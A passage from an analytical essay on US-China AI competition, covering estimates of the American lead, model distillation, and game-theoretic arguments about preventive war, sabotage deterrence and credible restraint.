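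Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system and large population give its companies more data to train on. She argues that laboratories in both countries train mostly on the same public internet, of which only about 1.1 percent is in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Raw text also matters less than it did, because laboratories now do much of their work in post-training, which uses specialised data to teach an already trained model specific skills. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic would rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026. China's industry for producing this specialised data is much less developed than the American one.

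She also rejects the common argument that China is better at adopting AI, so the United States would lose its only advantage in a slowdown. She complains more broadly that people mistake Chinese plans for achievements and treat a few examples as typical of the whole country. But adoption is the hardest of these worries to dismiss. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes growing use of Chinese open-weight models around the world, including in the United States, and Anthropic has accepted that faster adoption could outweigh weaker models.

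Some of the anxiety could also be rational. Suppose an American official thinks that losing the lead to China would be ten times as bad as rushing unnecessarily. She will prefer to rush unless a measurement makes her more than about 91 percent sure that the lead is safe. If she had read Friedman's results, she would distrust such certainty in herself, so training officials to be less overconfident might make the leading country less willing to slow down.

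The bargaining formula predicts that a country that overrates its rival will accept a smaller share in a deal, because it expects less from a race. But American officials who worry about China mostly propose export controls and faster development. One explanation is that they expect China to use any agreement to catch up, so they fear a deal as much as the race.

### Who benefits from the idea of a race

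The fear that China is catching up is also useful to American technology companies, which have promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a research paper by its author and colleagues including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the idea to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead.

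Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner, who called for a huge expansion of data centres and energy to beat China, started a fund that invests mostly in those industries.

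People who share the fear have used it to support conflicting policies. Zuckerberg wanted less regulation, while Amodei wants tighter export controls and a managed slowdown. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also supported research centres that promoted export controls.

Someone who profits from a belief may still be right, and the article accepts that some advocates are sincere. But errors that profit advocates are probably more likely to survive. Contractors gain nothing by telling Congress that the American lead is comfortable, and companies that oppose regulation gain nothing by saying there is time to write it. Their arguments depend on China looking close enough to be a threat, so fewer people promote evidence that it is far behind.

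### How China describes its own position

Chinese officials and engineers have been fairly open that China is behind in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country had to face up to its gaps. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap might be widening. A few months later, Sacks praised one of Tang's models as equal to the American ones.

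These statements may also be self-interested. Chinese companies want state support and access to better chips, and an industry that looks weak is less likely to provoke American restrictions. But Moonshot also admitted, in an announcement meant to attract customers, that K3 trailed the best American models overall, even though it had a strong incentive to overstate its abilities.

China does not seem to need much convincing about the present gap, but it is less willing to accept American proposals based on it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Readers who see the essay this way will treat American statements about the lead as part of that attempt.

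Chinese leaders would find the private judgement of their own engineers stronger evidence, because those engineers have no American interest to serve. Lin's estimate is about as pessimistic as Washington could hope for, and it still leaves a one in five chance of overtaking. Xi called on the country to redouble its efforts in the same speech in which he acknowledged the gap.

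## Whether an AI lead compounds or erodes

Justin Lin gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American laboratories. Because a treaty lasts for years, conflicting forecasts of this kind can block one even if the United States and China agree on the size of today's lead.

### Agreeing about today and waiting anyway

Suppose again that racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and that both sides estimate the leader's current chance of winning at 0.6. If neither expected that chance to change, the leader would accept a share of at least 0.5, the follower would concede up to 0.7, and they could settle at 0.6.

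But suppose the leader expects its chance to rise to 0.9 within a year because its models are speeding up its research. The follower thinks it is catching up and expects the leader's chance to fall to 0.5. The leader could wait a year and then race for an expected 0.8, so it wants at least 0.8 now. The follower will concede at most 0.6. No division satisfies both, and each prefers to wait because it expects better terms next year.

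The two sides disagree only about next year, and their forecasts differ by 0.4, which is twice their combined costs. A joint test of today's models would confirm the current figure of 0.6, which both already accept, and would not change either forecast. Both would see a treaty that froze development as a loss, because each would give up gains it expects to make.

Waiting may also harm both sides. If each side lost a further 0.1 to accidents or sabotage in another year of racing, the leader would settle for 0.7 and the follower would concede 0.7, so a deal would be just possible. If the losses were smaller, at least one side would have to change its forecast before a deal was possible.

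### Reasons to expect a lead to grow

Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better training methods sooner, and those methods get more out of every chip. As models take over more of the research, the best models help build their successors. Revenue also adds to the advantage because it pays for more chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away.

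Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary widely. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to 1, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses about 5 to 1. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in October 2026 that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

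Having more computing power does not by itself make a lead grow. Suppose each side's effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows fourfold every six months. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's power is a year behind, and it will still be a year behind next year. The lead would lengthen only if the leader's power grew faster than the follower's. With 64 times the follower's power, the leader would be 18 months ahead.

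In Anthropic's figures, Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. That would double the ratio between the two companies and add three months in this example. The AI Futures Project expects the overall gap in computing power to stay about the same size. It estimates that Chinese companies pay around 60 percent more for computing than they would without sanctions, and spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025.

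The idea that AI will speed up AI research is the main reason to expect a lead to grow without limit, but a speedup can widen the gap in capability without lengthening the lead in months. Suppose that models above a certain level double the speed of research, and that the leader reaches this level eight months before the follower. In those eight months the leader makes 16 months of progress at the old pace. When the follower reaches the same level, its research also doubles in speed, so it makes the same progress in eight months. The gap in capability has doubled, but the follower is still eight months behind.

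Even if each further improvement speeds up research again, the lead in months grows only if the follower doesn't get the same boost when it reaches the same level. A shortage of chips could prevent that boost, because research agents need computing power to run and to test their ideas.

OpenAI has described a project in which three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any of the code by hand. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that the team spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad code from the agents, and that the engineers' main job became designing the environment in which the agents worked. The project involved ordinary software and a very small team, so it provides little evidence about the speed of AI research, but it suggests that people remain a bottleneck after they stop writing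 code.

### Reasons to expect a lead to shrink

A follower can learn from the leader's work without paying for all of it, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a developer can target a particular skill by choosing what to ask. Distillation has many legitimate uses. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its own image generator into smaller versions and published them.

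American companies object to rivals doing this without permission and on a huge scale. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had extracted about 16 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax extracted roughly 13 million of them, concentrating on programming by AI agents. ChinaTalk adds that in September a campaign by Alibaba reached 151 million exchanges. Three American security agencies made similar accusations that month. Beijing rejected the accusations and said many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

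ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of how much distillation shortens the American lead. The institute starts from a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is scarce and includes DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, so the true effect could be quite different.

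Distillation is only one way to follow closely, a practice ChinaTalk calls "drafting", as in cycling. Chinese laboratories can read about methods that American ones have shown to work, hire people who know them, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Some may steal secrets. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. Ideas also flow from China to the United States. Qian cites research in which Chinese talent makes up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States, and American companies can study every model that China publishes.

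The resulting models can be much cheaper to use. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two models of similar ability on short hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Prices affect how quickly other countries adopt a model, though they do not measure what it cost to develop.

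Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently cannot get everything they need by watching others. McGuire said in his Council on Foreign Relations interview that distillation can replace only part of the training process.

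Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. A Chinese official therefore needs another reason to expect China to overtake the United States, such as a new training method or a large supply of domestic chips. China's many developers may improve its chances of finding a new method. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. But the Chinese developers have to share the country's scarce chips.

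### Estimates of the gap in months

Epoch AI compares the best models from each country using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its separate comparison of open-weight and closed models does not directly measure the gap between countries, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. UK AISI tested only hacking, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like an American model four months older on 70 short tasks and like one almost seven months older on simulated networks. Sullivan and McGuire gave their own judgements of the frontier as a whole.

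| Source | Estimated lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on the two countries | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | best Chinese and American models on a broad index, since 2023 |
| Epoch AI on open-weight models | 4 months on average | best open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only, mid-2026 |
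| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | about 6 months | personal judgement, October 2026 |
| McGuire, for the Council on Foreign Relations | 6 to 12 months | personal judgement, September 2026 |

These estimates are close enough that the two governments could probably agree on "about half a year" for public models. The true American lead may be longer. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. But UK AISI may have overestimated the lead, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

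Percentages give a different impression. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7 percent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, and none shows how long the gap takes to close. Epoch found an average 8-point gap between open and closed models, which is only about 5 percent of the leading score but took the open models four months to close.

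### From DeepSeek R1 to the end of 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which persuaded many Americans that China had caught up. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024). It was therefore one month behind if matched with o1 and four months behind if matched with o1-mini. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, says this problem arises because progress comes in separate releases, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores.

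The gap seems to have widened during 2025. In May, the security company Recorded Future estimated it at three to six months. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September. As of December, the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in Epoch's data still scored below OpenAI's o3, released in April. CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

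The American lead narrowed again in 2026, to four months for open-weight models according to Epoch and four to seven months in hacking according to UK AISI. Kimi K3 entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in third place in July, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by September. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came within three points of the top in October. Seven weeks after China Daily reported the smallest gap on record, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

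Over these two years the gap has moved up and down with each release but shows no clear trend. This fits the idea that a large American advantage in computing power and a large Chinese benefit from drafting roughly cancel out. It is poor evidence that China is overtaking the United States or that the American lead grows by itself.

A lead can stay constant in months while the difference in ability grows. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. A seven-month gap is worth about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one. An American official looking at the points could conclude that the lead is compounding, while a Chinese official looking at the months could conclude that it isn't.

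### What a lead is worth if adoption is slow

Both forecasts in the waiting example assume that the country with the best models gets most of the benefit. Ding disputes this in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics, not new weapons.

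Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a government with a new AI capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that the source for this claim is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the armies have shortened their development cycles, and that people have exaggerated how much AI the drones there use.

If AI takes 20 years to spread through an economy, an eight-month head start is about 3 percent of the process, and a year of racing would change each side's prospects very little. Suppose the leader expects its chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.65, while the follower expects the leader's chance to fall to 0.55. If the leader will accept as little as 0.55 and the follower will concede as much as 0.65, they can settle at 0.6 even though they disagree about who is gaining.

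Slow adoption could also shift the dispute to how widely each country uses AI. Ding thinks China suffers from a "diffusion deficit", and notes that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Chan, in testimony to Congress, described AI Plus, a national programme to put AI into Chinese factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The programme's existence doesn't prove that anyone uses the technology, and cloud computing may be a poor guide to AI use. Still, adoption changes slowly and governments can survey it, so two forecasts of it for the coming year should not differ by much.

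Ding also warns that export controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips. If AI matters most ten years from now, controls that lengthen the American lead in 2027 could shorten it by then.

A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that he barely considers whether AI might improve itself very quickly. His evidence does come from technologies that could not help people adopt them. AI agents might rewrite a company's software or retrain its staff, in which case the decades electricity took to spread would be a bad guide. This dispute is very important to the bargain, because the faster AI turns into power, the more a small difference in forecasts matters.

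### Evidence that would bring the forecasts together

The crackdown on distillation is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Both leading American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale extraction. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early results show a 90 to 99 percent cut in the data that distillers collect. In OpenAI's tests, the rate at which attackers recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

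If those defences hold and the Institute for Progress is right, the gap should grow from about seven months towards 13. If the defences hold but the gap is still about seven months after a year or more, Chinese laboratories depend less on American models than Washington thinks, and American officials should lower their forecast. An unchanged gap could also mean that distillers have found ways around the defences, as Anthropic itself expects them to. Chinese resellers already sell access to Claude through foreign servers, and distillers can still see what a model does when it writes and runs code, even if its reasoning is hidden.

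A second test is whether Chinese companies can do without foreign chips. McGuire argued in July that K3 showed China becoming more reliant on American technology. If a Chinese developer could both train a near-frontier model and serve it to customers entirely on Chinese chips, that would be strong evidence against him. If Chinese companies instead kept relying on foreign chips, and Huawei's output fell further behind Nvidia's, Chinese officials would have less reason to expect China to catch up.

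It would also help to know whether AI is speeding up AI research at the leading companies. A compounding lead would show up as a gap, measured in months, that kept growing on several different tests through more than one round of releases from each side. Faster American releases alone would not show this, because Chinese laboratories might speed up by the same amount a few months later.

The developers who could answer these questions soonest have reasons not to share what they know. Chinese developers know how much they rely on distillation, but admitting it would invite tighter restrictions. American developers know how much their unreleased models help their researchers, but Chinese officials would suspect them of exaggerating if they disclosed it. A frank exchange could answer the questions in a week, while public results will probably take a year or two.

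The two governments could also make the terms depend on whose forecast turns out to be right. In the waiting example, the leader might receive 0.85 of the benefits if the gap is longer than a year on an agreed date, and 0.55 if it is not. The leader expects to get 0.85, more than the 0.8 it could expect from waiting. The follower expects to concede 0.55, less than its limit of 0.6. Each would sign because it expects the result to favor it. They would have to choose the test in advance, and the side whose forecast was wrong would still have to accept the worse terms when the result came in.

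## Why a clear and growing lead can still block agreement

Terms that depend on a future test work only if the stronger side still accepts them once the result is known. Fearon showed that doubt about this can by itself prevent a settlement, even if both sides agree on the current balance of power and how it will change. The rising side cannot convincingly promise to keep a bargain once it is strong enough to demand a better one, so the declining side may fight while its prospects are still good. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that this commitment problem explains some wars that uncertainty about strength cannot.

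### A two-round example

Suppose a leader and a follower divide a good worth 1 in each of two rounds, and both value the second round as much as the first. In each round the leader makes a final offer, and the follower either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight keeps the whole good from then on, so a fight in the first round settles both rounds. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Both sides know all of this, including how the leader's chance of winning will change.

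In the first round, the leader's chance of winning a war is only 0.4. A country can lead in AI and still have poor odds in a war if its lead has not yet become military strength. If the follower fights immediately, its expected payoff is 0.6 times the value of the two rounds, minus the cost of war, or 1.1.

If the follower waits, the most it can get in the first round is the whole good, worth 1. Suppose the leader's odds of winning then rise to 0.9. The follower would expect to win 0.1 by fighting in the second round and lose 0.1 in the fighting, so the leader doesn't have to offer it anything. Waiting is worth at most 1.0, which is less than the follower expects from fighting now, so it fights. If the leader's odds rise only to 0.7, the leader has to offer 0.2 in the second round. Waiting can then bring 1.2, which is enough to keep the follower from fighting.

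| Leader's odds in the second round | Follower's gain from fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | no fight |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | follower indifferent |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | fight |

Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. The leader expects only 0.7 from fighting. If it instead gave up all of the first round and 0.15 of the second, it would get 0.85 and the follower would get 1.15. But by the second round the follower could gain nothing by fighting, so the leader could keep the promised 0.15 without consequence. The follower foresees this, so the promise does not stop it from fighting.

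The result depends on who makes the last offer. If the follower made that offer in the second round, it could give the leader 0.8, the amount the leader would get by fighting, and keep 0.2. Waiting would then be worth 1.2 even at odds of 0.9.

Whether a shift in power causes a fight also depends on how many rounds follow it. If ten rounds followed, a rise in the leader's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5 would be enough. The follower would expect 6.5 from fighting now and at most 5.9 from waiting, because even the most generous offer in the current round could not make up for worse terms in the next ten.

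Under Powell's general rule, bargaining fails if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one round to the next. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. In his version of the preventive-war model, the declining side makes the offers and fighting destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake. If that fraction is 10 percent and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, a jump of more than about 11 percentage points in the rising side's chance of winning leads to war.

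### When agreement about the future leads to war

In such cases, Fearon wrote, the two sides fight partly because they agree about their relative power. The two-round example shows how clarity can lead to a fight. Suppose the follower thinks the leader's second-round odds are equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Waiting would then bring the follower 1.4 or 1.0, an average of 1.2, so it does not fight. If the leader proves that the odds will be 0.9, the follower attacks, because waiting would bring it only 1.0.

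McGuire expected a wide and rapidly growing gap to persuade China to negotiate. The same gap could have the opposite effect if China were still able to resist. A country that has already lost that ability might accept whatever terms it can get, but one that will lose it by next year has a reason to act now. China would be in the second position if the American lead became obvious before it became decisive.

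In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised not to do this, but Fearon thought such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

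The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon concluded more cautiously that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably did not cause the war alone, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

Whether a follower fights also depends on how much damage it would suffer. In the two-round example, it prefers to wait if that damage exceeds 0.2, whatever the leader's later odds. A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than that, which is a good reason to doubt that China would start one over a lead in AI, unless it thought its survival was at stake.

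### Sabotage and deterrence

A follower that would lose too much from a war may have other ways to slow its rival down that harm it less. If a cyberattack on the leader's data centres reduced the follower's payoff by 0.05 and kept the leader's second-round odds at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the follower would get 0.2 in the second round instead of nothing. The attack would therefore leave the follower better off as long as it did not start a war.

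In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which each country expects its rivals to sabotage any bid to dominate through superintelligence, so none attempts one. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Under it, a large lead would expose the leader to attack rather than force the follower to settle.

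The two-round example shows why such a threat might work if the leader's odds no longer rise automatically, and the leader instead chooses whether to build up its strength while the follower watches. To prevent a fight, the leader has to leave the follower at least 1.1 over the two rounds. It can therefore keep no more than 0.9 whether its odds stay at 0.4 or rise to 0.7, so building up to 0.7 gains it nothing. Raising its odds to 0.9 would leave it worse off, because the follower would fight and the leader would expect only 0.7.

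Secrecy changes this. If the follower expects the odds to stay at 0.4, the leader can keep 0.4 of the first round, then reveal odds of 0.9 and take all of the second, for a total of 1.4.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analysed this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not economic growth, so a rival can deter them. In their model, peace prevails when the investment is fully visible, because the threat of preventive war is enough to deter a state from investing. When a state might invest undetected, its rivals may attack on ambiguous evidence, and sometimes attack a state that is not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

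Their argument qualifies the warning about clarity. Showing a rival that a steep, unstoppable rise is coming may provoke an attack, but showing that no such rise is under way may prevent one. That reassurance is hard to provide in AI, because companies keep their best models to themselves and, as Pruet and colleagues warned, important discoveries might come from one small data centre.

Sabotage as deterrence has the same weakness, since the saboteur has to know which project to attack and when. An attack too early looks like unprovoked aggression, while an attack after the developer has copied the model elsewhere may achieve little. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected to earlier theories of the commitment problem partly because those theories did not explain how fighting solves the problem, short of destroying one side. If a leader can rebuild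 a data centre within a year, the follower then has to decide again whether to attack.

Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. At the low end are Zachary Burdette and colleagues, whose 2025 article describes six ways AI could cause a major war and explains "why it probably won't".

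### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. The same assumptions would give a rival a strong reason to stop the leading project by force.

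Katzke and Futerman named three ways to avoid that danger: the rival might not realise what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rival might believe it could still win. Their assumptions exclude the first, and they thought a project of the necessary size could not stay secret. That leaves the third, a close race. A clear American lead would rule that out too, because China would know it was losing. On these assumptions, a clear lead is more dangerous than a close race.

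The two authors expected an attacker to attempt a limited strike, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and to hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They noted that non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response.

They accept that their conclusion requires AI to improve military power suddenly and undermine nuclear deterrence, since a rival could keep pace with gradual progress. Ding's evidence that earlier technologies spread slowly makes this less likely, and a slower transition would make both a strike and a surrender less urgent.

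They also argued that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would cheat even if certain the other was complying. If they are right, verification could be enough to make an agreement hold. They expected verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful, since companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres, and often on the same chips, that they use to serve customers.

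### Why the leader might prefer to wait

The leader has its own reason to avoid a lasting settlement. Suppose it does not expect an early attack and can take 0.5 of the stakes in the first round, then 0.8 in the second, when its chance of winning a war is 0.7. It will get a total of 1.3 by waiting, so it will reject any permanent division that gives it less than 0.65 a round.

If the leader took 0.65 in each round, both sides would do as well as by waiting, and better if the race itself harms them. But the follower would have to give up 0.15 in the first round in exchange for 0.15 in the second, when the leader could still demand 0.8. If the leader did so, the follower would end up with 0.55 instead of 0.7.

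The threat of an early attack forces a rising leader to make concessions at the start. In the table's first row, the leader has to offer the follower 0.9 of the first round to prevent a fight, and then takes 0.8 of the second. A government that thought it was winning would have to make its largest concession first, which few voters or officials would welcome.

finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares some long-term agreements to insurance, which benefits both parties only while neither knows what will happen. A leader that is sure of winning has no similar need for protection. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to offer China generous terms at exactly that point. Chinese leaders would have to ask why the United States would still honour them after it no longer needed anything in return.

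Statements by American writers can make it harder for rivals to believe that a dominant United States would keep its promises. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they expect China and Russia to read such statements as a threat. A country that won the AI race might still keep its word if AI made it so rich that sharing cost it little. Patell and Guest also think a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant, though probably not enough to make its promises credible.

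The leader also has to pay to stay ahead while it waits. Powell points to a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he asked whether the country might have a duty to start the war at a time of its choosing. An expensive lead can push a government towards a settlement, but also towards attacking its rival while it still has the advantage.

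### Signals of restraint

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest replied that this overlooks ways to build that trust. They asked how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made doing so easy, and tested possible signals in a simple game.

In the game, one country will gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The country sends a signal, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war, and if there is no war, the country decides whether to exploit its advantage. In a numerical example, war lowers each side's payoff by 10, while exploitation raises an aggressive country's payoff by 50 and lowers the rival's by 100. A restrained country gains nothing from exploitation.

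Like the announcements of strength in Fearon's model, a promise reveals nothing, because both kinds of country would make it to avoid the war. It works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 50, because then even an aggressive country keeps it. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive country would still gain 20 by cheating.

Spending money in advance does not help. An aggressive country has more to gain from avoiding war, so it will pay at least as much as a restrained one, and money already spent does not change its later choice. Patell and Guest were more hopeful about deposits that a country recovers as long as it behaves, but these too would have to be worth at least 50. If AI brought enormous wealth, a deposit that looks huge today might later be trivial.

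Intentions can also change. Suppose the rival is sure that the current government is restrained but thinks a later one might not be. The rival will hold back only if it thinks the chance of such a change is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from exploitation, which is 10 percent with these numbers. A new president or defence secretary could push its estimate above that level.

Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure about the future. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if it is, and a 20 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The combined chance of exploitation is 5 percent, which is below the 10 percent limit. If the rival became certain that the United States would get the advantage, that chance would rise to 20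 percent, even if its view of American intentions stayed the same. Reassurance that is enough while the race is uncertain could therefore fail once the lead is clear.

Suggested measures include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, adding that principle to the documents that describe how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. American presidents have carried out limited strikes without prior approval from Congress, including on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. Some proposed reforms might not cover a strike by AI weapons. A 2014 bill applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI strike might meet neither condition.

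These measures could also alarm the rival, which might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. The government's promises would have to cover companies too. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

### Verification and built-in limits

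A government could try to make exploitation impossible instead of deterring it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or that refuse to help attack another country, whatever their operators ask.

A rival would then need evidence that the systems it knows about have these limits and that no other systems exist. Gathering that evidence would involve the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. Even reliable limits might not last, because the United States could later remove them, and a restricted model might help build an unrestricted successor.

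Engineers have proposed chips that enforce agreed rules on the computing they perform, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their developers estimate the technology may take several years. It would also leave open some routes to military power, since an AI that could not design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or biology that people could turn into weapons.

Verification can be useful even though inspectors cannot stop a government from expelling them, because the expulsion itself is a warning. In the two-round example, a follower that learns of a build-up while the leader's odds are still 0.5 has much more leverage than one that learns when they have reached 0.9. Inspections therefore help most when they detect a change long before it is complete.

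### Terms in stages

Powell's rule suggests that gradual change is safer than sudden change. He describes a model of Fearon's in which territory brings military strength, so each concession by the declining state strengthens its rival and leads to another demand. The declining state still does not fight as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance suddenly.

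A 50-point rise in the leader's odds, from 0.4 to 0.9, is far above the 11-point limit in Powell's calculation if it happens in one step. If it happened in five steps of 10 points, each step would be below the limit, and the leader could make concessions at each one.

Making concessions in stages does not remove the fear that one will lead to the next. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finnish leaders refused largely because they expected him to use the new position to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

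In AI, the leader could agree to slow down or, at each stage, give the follower something such as chips or access to models to keep the balance from shifting too fast. Fearon noted that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength if this avoids an attack, and that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century powers sometimes compensated rivals for territorial gains in this way. American officials would find such concessions hard to accept, because export controls have the opposite purpose. This staged approach would also fail if AI power came in a sudden leap, as Pruet and colleagues thought possible, because there would be no intermediate steps to bargain over.

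### Outside guarantors

Contracts hold within a country because courts can enforce them. Powell compared peace agreements to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but works only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. An international guarantor would need similar power to enforce an agreement on the leading AI country.

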